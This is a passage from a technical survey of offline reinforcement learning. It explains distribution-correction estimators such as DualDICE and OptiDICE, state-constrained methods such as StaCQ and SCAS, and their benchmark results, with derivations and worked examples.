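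Classifiers also fail when the distributions barely overlap, which Chen and colleagues call a density chasm. Suppose the policy spends half its time in a region that has a probability of one in two million under the data distribution. A dataset of 100,000 samples will probably contain nothing from that region, so the classifier cannot distinguish a ratio of a million from an infinite one. Its output there depends on the network's design and how long it trains.

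### The DualDICE change of variables

Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, found a way to estimate the ratio without samples from the new policy. Their derivation starts from a fact about quadratics: for $m>0$, the expression $\tfrac12mx^2-nx$ is smallest at $x=n/m$. Setting $m=\mu_\beta(s,a)$ and $n=\mu_\pi(s,a)$ for every pair shows that the function $x(s,a)$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\beta}\big[x(s,a)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\big[x(s,a)\big]$$

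is the density ratio $w$. The dataset provides samples for the average over $\mu_\beta$, but not for the one over $\mu_\pi$.

To remove the average over $\mu_\pi$, treat $x$ as if it were a reward and let $h$ be its Q-function under $\pi$:

$$h(s,a)=x(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T,\,a'\sim\pi}\big[h(s',a')\big].$$

Solving for $x$ and writing the visitation as a discounted sum over steps gives

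$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[x]&=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[h(s_t,a_t)-\gamma h(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]\\
&=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[h(s_t,a_t)]-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[h(s_t,a_t)]\\
&=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim d_0,\,a_0\sim\pi}[h(s_0,a_0)].
\end{aligned}$$

The top line replaces $x$ by the difference between successive values of $h$. The middle line splits the sum and renumbers the steps, so that the two sums contain the same terms except at $t=0$. Everything else cancels, as in the proof of the performance difference lemma. The problem becomes

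$$\min_h\;\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\beta}\Big[\big(h(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}[h(s',a')]\big)^2\Big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim d_0,\,a_0\sim\pi}[h(s_0,a_0)].$$

Estimating this objective requires only recorded transitions, sampled starting states, and actions sampled from the policy. At the minimum, the difference inside the square equals $w(s,a)$ and the objective equals $-\tfrac12(1+\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_\beta))$, so minimizing it also estimates the chi-squared divergence. PPO-DICE uses this change of variables for its penalty.

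The same algebra works for states, and we can check it on the two-state example. The ratios are 0.185 in $S$ and 9.24 in $B$. Treating them as rewards gives $h(B)=924$ and $h(S)=771$. Every run starts in $S$, so the formula gives an average ratio of $0.01\times771=7.71$ under the new policy. Averaging the ratios directly gives the same number: $0.168\times0.185+0.832\times9.24=7.71$.

Earlier estimators applied the flow equation directly and needed the behaviour policy's probability for every recorded action. DualDICE does not need these probabilities, so it can use data from several unknown policies. The data must still contain everything the new policy visits. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026), which describes the same family of estimators, explicitly assumes this, since the ratio does not exist otherwise.

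The squared term contains an average over next states, but a dataset usually has only one next state for each recorded state-action pair. Using that one sample adds $\gamma^2$ times the variance of $h(s',a')$ to the term's expected value. Suppose $h(s,a)=5$ and the next value is 0 or 10 with equal probability. With $\gamma=0.99$, the correct squared term is 0.0025, but the single-sample version averages 24.5. More data of the same kind would not reduce this error. An unbiased estimate would need two independent next states from the same pair, so researchers call this the double-sampling problem.

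DualDICE solves it with the identity $\tfrac12y^2=\max_\zeta(y\zeta-\tfrac12\zeta^2)$. Introducing a second function $\zeta(s,a)$ turns the problem into

$$\min_h\max_\zeta\;\mathbb{E}\big[(h(s,a)-\gamma h(s',a'))\,\zeta(s,a)-\tfrac12\zeta(s,a)^2\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[h(s_0,a_0)].$$

The next state now appears only linearly, so one sample gives an unbiased estimate. At the solution, $\zeta$ is the density ratio. However, this method requires training two networks against each other.

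Nachum and colleagues bound the mean squared error of estimating a policy's return from $N$ samples by a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, plus the errors from imperfect optimisation and limited function classes. The corresponding bound on the typical error shrinks only as $N^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. In experiments that solved the equations exactly, DualDICE and an earlier estimator did about equally well. With neural networks, DualDICE gave stable estimates on a pole-balancing task and a robot-arm task, while the earlier estimator was too unstable to learn anything on the arm. Replacing $\tfrac12x^2$ in the objective with $\tfrac23|x|^{3/2}$ consistently gave the best results in a simple navigation task, although the quadratic is the natural choice in theory.

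Training two functions against each other is reliable only if the problem is convex in one and concave in the other. GenDICE, a successor to DualDICE, needs its estimated ratio to be positive, which in practice requires a nonlinear function such as a square. Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2020) point out in *GradientDICE* that this nonlinearity destroys the convex-concave structure, so training may not converge. Their alternative drops the divergence and the need for positivity, and provably converges when the functions are linear, though this guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks.

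### Return maximisation as a linear program

DualDICE estimates the ratio for a given policy. To find a good policy, a learner could alternate between estimating the ratio and improving the policy, but the ratio would change each time the policy did. *Off-policy Reinforcement Learning with Optimistic Exploration and Distribution Correction* (2021) reports serious optimisation difficulties with this approach, partly because the changing policy may choose starting actions very unlike any in the data.

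Nachum, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *AlgaeDICE*, combined the two steps. For a fixed policy, the penalised return is the value of a linear program with an added divergence: maximise $\sum\mu r-\alpha D_f(\mu\|\mu_\beta)$ subject to the flow equation for that policy. Giving each state-action pair a Lagrange multiplier $Q(s,a)$ and using $f(x)=\tfrac12x^2$ leads to

$$\max_\pi\min_Q\;(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0,\,a_0\sim\pi}[Q(s_0,a_0)]+\frac{1}{2\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\beta}\Big[\big(r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}[Q(s',a')]-Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

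The squared term is the usual loss for training a Q-function. The starting-state term corrects for the mismatch in visitation, so if $Q$ is optimal for the current policy, the gradient of this objective is exactly the on-policy gradient of the penalised return.

Removing the double-sampling bias here adds a third function and produces a max-min-max problem. In experiments on simulated robots, AlgaeDICE left the bias in and used a slowly changing copy of $Q$ to stabilize the targets. It was roughly competitive with standard online algorithms. In a small maze with a fixed dataset from a random policy, AlgaeDICE did almost as well as it did online, while a standard algorithm deteriorated. But the objective still evaluates $Q$ at actions the new policy chooses, so extrapolation error can return.

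Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2021), in *OptiDICE*, avoided such actions by leaving the policy out of the program altogether. They maximise the same penalised return over all $\mu\ge0$ that satisfy the flow equation for states. With a multiplier $V(s)$ for each state, the Lagrangian is

$$\sum_{s,a}\mu r-\alpha D_f(\mu\|\mu_\beta)+\sum_s V(s)\Big[(1-\gamma)d_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{u,b}\mu(u,b)T(s\mid u,b)-\sum_a\mu(s,a)\Big].$$

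Now collect everything that multiplies $\mu(s,a)$. The reward contributes $r(s,a)$, the flow out of the state contributes $-V(s)$, and the flow into later states contributes $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$. Their sum,

$$A_V(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]-V(s),$$

has the form of an advantage. Writing $\mu=w\mu_\beta$ turns the Lagrangian into

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{d_0}[V(s)]+\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\beta}\big[w(s,a)A_V(s,a)-\alpha f(w(s,a))\big].$$

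Each $w(s,a)$ appears in its own term, so the maximisation over $w$ separates by pair. Setting the derivative $A_V-\alpha f'(w)$ to zero, and replacing negative solutions by zero, gives

$$w(s,a)=\max\Big(0,\;(f')^{-1}\big(A_V(s,a)/\alpha\big)\Big).$$

With KL, the ratio is $\exp(A_V/\alpha-1)$, the same exponential weighting as in REPS. With chi-squared, it is $\max(0,\,1+A_V/(2\alpha))$, so pairs with an advantage below $-2\alpha$ get zero weight. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the ratio more sensitive to the advantage, because departures from the data are penalized less.

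Putting this solution back into the Lagrangian leaves a single minimisation over $V$:

$$\min_V\;(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{d_0}[V(s)]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\beta}\big[f^*_+\big(A_V(s,a)/\alpha\big)\big],\qquad f^*_+(y)=\max_{x\ge0}\,\big(xy-f(x)\big).$$

The problem is convex in $V$. It requires no opposing network and no action outside the dataset.

### From the ratio back to a policy

Since $\mu=w\mu_\beta$, the policy that produces this visitation is

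$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\beta(a\mid s)\,w(s,a)}{\sum_b\beta(b\mid s)\,w(s,b)}.$$

Suppose the recorded agent went right 80% of the time and left 20%, and the ratios are 0.25 and 4. The products are 0.2 and 0.8, so the new policy goes left 80% of the time. With many states or continuous actions, the learner can get the same result through weighted imitation, which maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu_\beta}\big[w(s,a)\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

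In each state, the policy that maximises this weighted log-likelihood is the one above.

Lee and colleagues found that weighted imitation worked poorly in practice. If the optimal policy differs greatly from the behaviour policy, few recorded samples have substantial weight, and the policy network learns little about the other states. They instead trained the policy on all recorded states, by maximising $\log w(s,a)$ over the policy's own actions minus the KL divergence from an estimate of the behaviour policy. This brings back an action constraint and the need to model the behaviour policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) criticises OptiDICE's extraction step for having no guarantee, and develops an alternative whose only requirement is that the class of candidate policies contains the right one.

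### Bias from a single next state

OptiDICE's formula for $A_V$ averages over next states, but its practical version uses only the recorded next state. Because $A_V$ is then passed through the convex function $f^*_+$, Jensen's inequality implies that this substitution can only bias the result upward. It introduces no error if transitions are deterministic.

The error favours risky actions. With chi-squared and $\alpha=0.5$, the weight is $w=\max(0,1+A_V)$. Suppose an action's single-sample advantage is equally likely to be 2 or $-4$. Its true advantage is $-1$, so its weight should be 0. The practical formula gives an average weight of 1.5, because it weights the good samples by 3 and clips the weight of the bad ones to 0, so they can't offset the good ones.

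*Relaxed Stationary Distribution Correction Estimation for Improved Offline Policy Optimization* (Kim, Ki and Lee, 2024) shows the effect in a small environment. A gamble gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the alternative always gives 2/3. The table lists the probability that the learned policy chooses the gamble.

| Penalty strength $\alpha$ | Exact average over next states | Single next state |
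|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.483 | 0.483 |
| 0.1 | 0.359 | 0.589 |
| 0.01 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

As the penalty weakens, the exact method moves towards the better option, while the approximation moves towards the worse one. At $\alpha=0.01$, the approximation also assigns a visitation of 0.0098 to the winning outcome of the gamble and zero to the losing one. No policy could produce these visitations, because the two outcomes are equally likely.

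Standard simulated robots have nearly deterministic dynamics, which may be why AlgaeDICE did well on them despite a similar approximation. Kim and colleagues warn that such approximations can still cause problems in deterministic tasks, because a network that treats similar states alike can make their different outcomes look random. The replication study *[Re] FairDICE* (2026) found the same shortcut in a recent method, whose formula required the transition probabilities but whose code used the single recorded next state.

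An obvious remedy is to train another function to predict $r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ and use its output in $f^*_+$. When Kim and colleagues tried this, both functions diverged. Since $f^*_+$ never decreases, minimising it can only push $V(s)$ up. The original objective also pushes down the next state's value, which appears with the opposite sign, but the extra function removes this downward pressure. Only the small term for the starting states still lowers $V$, so $V$ rises, the prediction rises with it, and $V$ rises further. Their solution temporarily allows negative ratios, which lets samples with low advantages pull $V$ back down. It substantially outperformed OptiDICE across standard benchmarks.

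### Variants that estimate only an action ratio

Many of the strongest recent methods in this family stabilise training differently. The full gradient adjusts $V(s)$ and $V(s')$ together, and the two adjustments often conflict. Semi-gradient methods treat the next state's value as a fixed target, as Q-learning does. They fit $Q(s,a)$ to $r+\gamma V(s')$, replace the starting states with recorded states, and solve

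$$\min_V\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\beta}\Big[V(s)+\alpha f^*_+\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\alpha}\Big)\Big].$$

Two papers from 2025, by Xu and colleagues and *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the result is not a visitation ratio. The derivative of $f^*_+$ is the weight $w$, so setting the derivative with respect to $V(s)$ to zero gives

$$\sum_a\beta(a\mid s)\,w(s,a)=1\quad\text{in every recorded state.}$$

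For a true visitation ratio, this sum would be $d_\pi(s)/d_\beta(s)$, which is 1 everywhere only if the policy visits each state as often as it appears in the data. The weights are instead the action ratio $\pi(a\mid s)/\beta(a\mid s)$, so a method that starts from a state-action penalty ends up with an action constraint.

The difference matters whenever someone uses the weights to predict a return or a cost. In the two-state example, suppose each step in $B$ costs 1. Both policies act alike in $B$, so the action ratio there is 1. The predicted cost per discounted step is therefore 0.09, but the actual cost is 0.83.

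Both papers propose the same kind of correction. The semi-gradient method supplies the action ratio $w(a\mid s)$, and the flow equation then determines the state ratio $w(s)$:

$$w(s)\,d_\beta(s)=(1-\gamma)d_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{u,b}T(s\mid u,b)\,w(u)\,w(b\mid u)\,\mu_\beta(u,b).$$

The policy is fixed here, so there is exactly one valid solution. Adding a convex penalty on $w(s)$ makes that solution easier to find from samples without changing it. An auxiliary function estimates the averages over actions and next states, which avoids the single-sample bias. The full ratio is $w(s)\,w(a\mid s)$.

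*Semi-gradient DICE* tested the correction by predicting the returns of learned policies on three simulated robots. The table gives the root-mean-square errors.

| Estimate of the ratio | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action ratio, uncorrected | 90.6 | 87.6 | 111.6 |
| IHOPE, a min-max correction | 78.6 | 57.9 | 90.0 |
| DualDICE | 58.1 | 162.8 | 20.5 |
| Corrected ratio | 20.7 | 26.4 | 9.2 |

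DualDICE's error on HalfCheetah is almost twice that of the uncorrected action ratio, so estimating the right quantity can still give worse results if training is unstable. DualDICE also had to evaluate actions outside the data, which the corrected method avoids.

CORSDICE, the paper's algorithm for tasks with safety limits, uses the corrected ratio and kept the cost below the limit on all 38 benchmark tasks. Its average costs in the three groups of tasks were 0.71, 0.77 and 0.85, with a limit of 1. COptiDICE, which uses the full gradient, averaged 1.78, 1.47 and 1.58. Imitating only the safe recordings also kept all three averages within the limit, but its average rewards were lower in every group.

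The two papers disagree about whether to train a policy with the true ratio. A chi-squared penalty can give zero weight to every action in a recorded state if the optimal policy avoids that state. *Semi-gradient DICE* treats this as a weakness of OptiDICE, because it leaves the policy undefined in that state and the data there unused. An action ratio averages 1 in every recorded state, so there is always an action to imitate. Xu and colleagues consider the zeros useful because networks generalise across similar states, so imitating even the best available action in a state that a good policy never visits can worsen the learned policy's behaviour elsewhere.

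Their algorithm, IDRL, removes all transitions with zero weight, re-estimates the ratio on the remaining data, and repeats. Each round constrains the policy to a better dataset, so the original dataset constrains it less. The table compares IDRL with two reduced versions and with SQL, a semi-gradient method that does no filtering. The SQL averages come from its scores on the individual datasets.

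| Method | Locomotion | Maze | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDRL | 90.8 | 80.3 | 74.8 |
| One round, corrected ratio | 73.2 | 68.8 | 70.5 |
| Repeated filtering with the action ratio | 56.8 | 51.3 | 67.8 |
| SQL | 83.2 | 71.8 | 72.1 |

The corrected ratio is clearly better for filtering than the action ratio, which can delete a transition from the middle of a useful run and leave the step before it without a reliable target. But a single round of filtering with the corrected ratio scores below SQL in all three groups, so most of IDRL's advantage comes from repeated filtering. An accurate visitation ratio does not by itself produce a better policy. PRDC, which constrains only actions, roughly matches IDRL's score of 99.5 on the Hopper medium data and beats its score of 58.4 on the HalfCheetah medium data.

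### What each constraint needs from the data

The choice of constraint determines which samples a learner has to collect.

| Visitation | With fresh samples from the policy | From a fixed dataset |
|---|---|---|
| States | Classifier on states; no recorded actions needed | Flow equation, with recorded actions weighted by $\pi/\beta$ |
| State-action pairs | Classifier on pairs | DualDICE or OptiDICE, with transitions and starting states |
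| Transitions, same dynamics | Same ratio as for pairs | Same ratio as for pairs |
| Transitions, changed dynamics | Classifier on triples, with samples from both environments | Not identifiable from source data alone |

A state ratio is simpler than a state-action ratio but can be harder to estimate offline. The recorded next states depend on the behaviour policy's actions, so the learner has to reweight those actions to estimate where its own policy would go. *Occupancy-based Policy Gradient* (Huang and Jiang, 2024) therefore assumes that the behaviour policy is known. Its method learns how state visitation responds to changes in the policy through a series of ordinary regressions, with no opposing network. Where coverage is poor, it caps the policy's visitation at a fixed multiple of the data's and optimises only the return from the part below the cap. The guarantee for the online version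 requires a number of samples proportional to $H^6$, where $H$ is the length of the task. *Average-DICE* (2025) also estimates the state ratio by regression.

*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) estimates the state-action ratio for a new task without further training. It computes the ratio from the outputs of a network pretrained to predict how often each of many policies will reach each part of the data. The estimate's accuracy depends on how well that network represents the new policy.

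When the dynamics stay the same, estimating a transition ratio takes no more work than estimating a state-action ratio. If the dynamics change, DualDICE and OptiDICE would still run on the source data, but they would estimate the policy's visitation in the source environment. Isolating the change in dynamics requires transitions from the target environment, which a pair of classifiers can compare with the source data.

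More samples from the same distribution cannot fill a gap in coverage. Chen and colleagues distinguish thin overlap, where estimates converge but may do so slowly, from missing overlap, where the data do not determine the answer. When overlap is missing, a learner can at best bound a policy's return above and below, and only by assuming something about the unseen region, such as that rewards vary smoothly across states.

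## State visitation constraints in an unchanged environment

A strict state-action constraint kept the warehouse robot from ever driving counterclockwise around the table. But if its first step in that direction ends at a position it has often visited, the data show what can happen from there, and the learner has to guess the result of only that one step. A state constraint therefore accepts an unseen action if it leads to a state in the data.

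### A penalty on state distributions

In *Off-Policy Policy Gradient Algorithms by Constraining the State Distribution Shift*, Islam, Teru and colleagues (2019) added a penalty on the state gap to online algorithms that reuse old data. They first trained DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, only on transitions that were at least a set number of episodes old. The agent performed worse as the data got older. Using only the newest data could also hurt performance, probably because they covered too few states.

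Their penalty is $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(d_\beta\|d_\pi)$. To estimate it, they trained variational autoencoders, generative models that give a lower bound on the log density of their inputs. They used all stored transitions as samples from $d_\beta$ and took samples from $d_\pi$ from the latest runs, in which the agent followed its current policy with noise added to the actions.

Gradient descent can reduce the penalty only if the density estimate depends on the policy's parameters. Islam and colleagues therefore had the policy network output features of each state along with an action, and modelled the density of those features. But this gradient doesn't account for how a change in actions would alter later states. The network could lower the penalty just by encoding the same states differently.

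The direction of the KL divergence is also a weakness because, as in the example of the two drivers, $\mathrm{KL}(d_\beta\|d_\pi)$ stays finite when the policy visits states that are absent from the data.

The penalty improved DDPG and TD3 on all the simulated robots tested, and SAC on two of three. Islam and colleagues also added it to BCQ on fixed datasets and reported gains. They had no fresh runs in that setting, so they used the newest part of the dataset in place of the states the learned policy visits. The penalty therefore compared two parts of the dataset, and the gains are only weak evidence that constraining the learned policy's visitation helps.

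### Reachable states

Hepburn, Jin and Montana (2024), in *State-Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the penalty with a rule for each step. In a deterministic environment, a state $s'$ is reachable from $s$ if some action leads from $s$ to $s'$ with certainty. Write $R(s)$ for the set of states reachable from $s$, and $\mathcal D$ for the dataset. The learner estimates $Q(s,s')$, the value of moving from $s$ to $s'$ and then continuing as well as possible:

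$$Q(s,s') \leftarrow r(s,s') + \gamma\max_{s''\in\mathcal D\cap R(s')}Q(s',s'').$$

The corresponding rule for state-action pairs takes the maximum only over actions recorded in $s'$, while the state rule takes it over every recorded state the agent could reach from $s'$, even if that move was never recorded.

Suppose one recorded run goes through cells 1, 2, 3 and 4 of a maze, and another goes through cells 5, 6, 7 and 8. Entering cell 4 gives a reward of 0.2, entering cell 8 gives a reward of 1, and each run stays in its last cell. Cells 2 and 6 are neighbours, but no recorded run moved between them. The agent starts in cell 1, and $\gamma=0.9$.

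If the agent can use only recorded state-action pairs, its best option is the path to cell 4, for a return of $0.9^2\times0.2=0.162$. Under the state rule, it can move from cell 2 to cell 6 and continue to cell 8, for a return of $0.9^3=0.729$. If the data contain equal numbers of runs on the two paths, the new policy visits cells 1 and 2 twice as often as they appear in the data, and cells 6, 7 and 8 1.8 times as often. The state KL is 0.61, but the state-action KL is infinite because the move from cell 2 to cell 6 is not in the data.

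Hepburn and colleagues prove that their state rule never produces a worse policy than the state-action rule in a deterministic environment where rewards depend only on the current and next states. Every recorded action leads to a recorded, reachable state, so the state rule keeps every option the state-action rule allows and may add others. The maximum over these options therefore cannot be lower, and the agent can carry out every option because reachability is exact.

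The rule for state constraints finds the optimal policy if the data contain every state, whereas the rule for state-action pairs needs data on every action in every state. With 57 states and four actions, that means at least 57 records instead of 228. The state rule can use fewer records because it relies on knowing which states are reachable, which the missing records would otherwise have shown.

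In their own demonstration, four recorded runs covered 57 cells of a 10-by-10 maze. The state rule reached the goal from all 57, while the state-action rule reached it from only 11, no more than plain imitation did. The learner could treat any two neighbouring recorded cells as connected, which was always correct in this maze because walls filled whole cells and so could not separate them.

The rule constrains the support of the agent's state distribution $d_\pi$ but not its density. If the agent starts in a recorded state and every step leads to another recorded state, $d_\pi$ is positive only where $d_\beta$ is. But the agent may spend most of its time in a state that appears only once in the data. One record is enough to learn a deterministic transition but not a noisy one. Guarantees based on coverage of state-action pairs also do not apply to pairs missing from the data.

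### StaCQ

For robots, the learner has to estimate reachability from data. Hepburn and colleagues' algorithm, StaCQ, trains two kinds of neural network on the recorded transitions. A forward model $f(s,a)$ predicts the next state, and an inverse model $I(s,s')$ predicts the action that connects two states. StaCQ counts a recorded state $\hat s$ as reachable from $s$ if

$$\big\|f\big(s,I(s,\hat s)\big)-\hat s\big\|_\infty\le\epsilon.$$

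The inverse model outputs an action, and the forward model must predict that this action leads close to $\hat s$. In the experiments, the error in each state variable had to be under 10% of the range that the forward model predicted for random actions. This range also narrows the search, since checking every pair of recorded states would take too long.

The critic, which estimates $Q(s,s')$, trains on all the pairs that pass the check. Another network predicts the rewards of moves the data lack. The policy then maximises

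$$\lambda\,Q\big(s,f(s,\pi(s))\big)-\big\|f(s,\pi(s))-\hat s^*\big\|^2,$$

where $\hat s^*$ is the reachable recorded state with the highest value. TD3+BC pulls the policy's action towards the recorded action, whereas StaCQ pulls the predicted next state towards the best recorded one. StaCQ also adds noise to the action before passing it to the forward model, so that the policy cannot rely on narrow errors in the model.

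The practical algorithm is less strict than the rule in the theorem. Its penalty only pushes the policy toward recorded states, and the critic's targets use predicted next states that may not be in the data.

The table shows D4RL scores for StaCQ, three model-free methods, and RAMBO, which trains on simulated runs from a deliberately pessimistic dynamics model. AntMaze is the maze task with the four-legged robot.

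| Dataset | BCQ | TD3+BC | IQL | RAMBO | StaCQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 46.6 | 48.3 | 47.4 | 77.6 | 57.6 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 41.1 | 44.6 | 44.2 | 68.9 | 52.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 87.8 | 90.7 | 86.7 | 93.7 | 96.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 60.9 | 59.3 | 66.3 | 92.8 | 101.8 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 51.0 | 60.9 | 94.7 | 96.6 | 99.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 85.9 | 98.0 | 91.5 | 83.3 | 111.2 |
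| Walker2d, medium | 73.7 | 83.7 | 78.3 | 86.9 | 93.1 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 60.7 | 81.8 | 73.9 | 85.0 | 87.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 94.5 | 110.1 | 109.6 | 68.3 | 114.8 |
| AntMaze, U-shaped | 70.0 | 78.6 | 87.5 | 25.0 | 88.6 |
| AntMaze, U-shaped, diverse | 44.0 | 71.4 | 62.2 | 0.0 | 60.4 |
| AntMaze, medium, play | 0.0 | 3.0 | 71.2 | 16.4 | 45.2 |
| AntMaze, medium, diverse | 0.0 | 10.6 | 70.0 | 23.2 | 46.8 |
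| AntMaze, large, play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 39.6 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| AntMaze, large, diverse | 0.0 | 0.2 | 47.5 | 2.4 | 37.0 |

StaCQ beats the three model-free methods on all nine locomotion datasets. RAMBO scores far higher than StaCQ on two of the HalfCheetah datasets and on data from random policies, where it scores 40.0, 21.6 and 11.5 on the three robots, compared with StaCQ's 24.3, 9.1 and 4.4.

Constraining only actions can produce similar gains. PRDC, which does this, outperforms StaCQ on HalfCheetah medium and performs about as well on Hopper medium. StaCQ also differs from TD3+BC in its learned models, number of critics and tuning, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of constraining states.

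IQL, which never evaluates an unseen action, outperforms StaCQ on all four medium and large maze datasets, although these mazes should favour StaCQ most because success there depends on joining pieces of different runs. StaCQ still does far better in them than BCQ and TD3+BC. Hepburn and colleagues suggest that IQL is ahead because of how it extracts a policy from its value estimates. Errors in the estimated reachability could also explain the result, since a single false connection can spoil a long route.

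### Returning to known states

An agent can also end up in a state outside the data through no choice of its own, for instance after a shove or an unusual start. Standard offline training covers only recorded states, so it doesn't teach the policy how to return to them. SDC (2022) and OSR (2023) add small random disturbances to recorded states during training and teach the policy to return. SDC compares the predicted next states with a generative model of recorded ones, while OSR uses an inverse model to choose the corrective action. Both need a separate penalty on unseen actions, and both treat all recorded states as equally good to return to.

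SCAS, from Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, directs the agent towards valuable states. Let $N(s'\mid s)$ be the frequency with which recorded transitions from $s$ lead to $s'$. SCAS looks for a distribution $N^*$ that favours high values but stays close to $N$:

$$\max_{N^*}\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim N^*}[V(s')]-\mathrm{KL}(N^*\|N)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad N^*(s'\mid s)=\frac{e^{\alpha V(s')}N(s'\mid s)}{Z(s)},$$

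where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. If two next states are equally common in the data and have values of 1 and 0.5, then $\alpha=5$, the setting in the experiments, puts 92% of the probability on the better one.

Next, SCAS adds Gaussian noise to the recorded state $s$ to get a nearby state $\hat s$. The policy should act in $\hat s$ so that the next state follows $N^*(\cdot\mid s)$. With a learned dynamics model $M$, this means minimising $\mathrm{KL}\big(N^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,M(\cdot\mid\hat s,\pi(\hat s))\big)$. Substituting the formula for $N^*$ and dropping terms that do not involve the policy turns this into maximising

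$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,s')\sim\mathcal D,\;\hat s}\left[\frac{e^{\alpha V(s')}}{Z(s)}\log M\big(s'\mid\hat s,\pi(\hat s)\big)\right].$$

Recorded transitions are already samples from $N$, so SCAS does not need SDC's generative model. $Z(s)$ is hard to estimate but only affects how much weight each starting state receives, so Mao and colleagues replace it with $e^{\alpha V(s)}$. With a model that predicts a single next state, the log-likelihood becomes a squared error, and the policy minimises

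$$\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\alpha(V(s')-V(s))}\,\big\|M(\hat s,\pi(\hat s))-s'\big\|^2\Big]$$

while also maximising its Q-value. A recorded step that raises the value by 0.2 gets a weight of 2.7, and one that lowers it by 0.2 gets 0.37.

Without the added noise, this term also constrains actions. In deterministic environments, the policy proportional to $\beta(a\mid s)\,e^{\alpha V(M(s,a))}$ is optimal for this term, and it only takes actions that the behaviour policy sometimes takes. A similar result holds when transitions are random. In experiments, SCAS's value estimates stayed near the true returns, while those of SDC and OSR diverged once Mao and colleagues removed the separate penalty.

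SCAS therefore also does less than StaCQ to join recorded paths. In the eight-cell maze, the only recorded step from cell 2 leads to cell 3, so the SCAS term pulls the agent there. Any preference for cell 6 would have to come from the Q-value of an unrecorded move, a kind of estimate that offline methods try to avoid.

SCAS averages 85.0 on the nine locomotion datasets in the table, below StaCQ's 90.4, but in the mazes it averages 68.5 to StaCQ's 51.6. SCAS used the same settings on every dataset, whereas StaCQ's penalty weight varied by robot and maze size. The maze results suggest that aiming for valuable next states can matter more than allowing unrecorded connections between states, although the two algorithms also differ in other ways.

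Mao and colleagues tested recovery in two ways. One test, in the locomotion tasks, added noise of magnitude 0.5 to the policy's actions for a varying number of steps per run. SCAS scored higher than TD3+BC, CQL and SDC at every level of disturbance, and its performance fell less.

Another experiment used a simple navigation task, with all data from a quarter of the map deleted and every test run starting inside the gap. SCAS left the gap after 22.8 steps on average and scored 572, while IQL took 37.7 steps and scored 335. The training noise had a standard deviation of only 0.003, on states scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, so SCAS was never trained to return from deep inside the gap. Its success there depended on the networks generalising. That is easy on an open map, where the same direction works almost everywhere, but would be harder when recovering a falling robot.

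Performance was best when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.001 or 0.01, worse with no noise, and much worse with a standard deviation of 1. Setting $\alpha$ to zero, which removes the preference for valuable states, also reduced performance sharply.

### Scoring actions and states separately

*Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents DOSER, which first checks whether an action is unfamiliar and then whether it leads to a familiar state. DOSER uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. One is trained on the recorded actions in each state and another on the recorded states. DOSER adds noise to an action or state, uses the matching model to restore it, and measures the error. It classifies the action or state as out-of-distribution if the error exceeds a high percentile of the errors on the recorded data, usually the 99th or the 80th.

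When the policy proposes an unfamiliar action, a dynamics model predicts the next state $s'_\pi$. DOSER also samples ten actions from its model of the behaviour policy, selects the one with the highest Q-value, $a^*$, and predicts its next state $s'_*$. The unfamiliar action counts as beneficial if $s'_\pi$ is familiar and $V(s'_\pi)\ge V(s'_*)$. Training then moves its Q-value towards

$$\eta\big[Q(s,a^*)+V(s'_\pi)-V(s'_*)\big],\qquad \eta=0.9.$$

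All other unfamiliar actions count as detrimental, and training pushes their Q-values towards the lowest possible return.

In cell 2 of the maze, the recorded move has a Q-value of 0.18 and leads to cell 3, which has a value of 0.2. The unrecorded move leads to cell 6, which has a value of 0.9. DOSER's target for the unrecorded move is therefore $0.9\times(0.18+0.9-0.2)=0.79$, close to its true value of 0.81. But the formula leaves out differences in immediate reward. If the unrecorded move carried an energy penalty of 0.5, its true value would fall to 0.31 and the target would still be 0.79.

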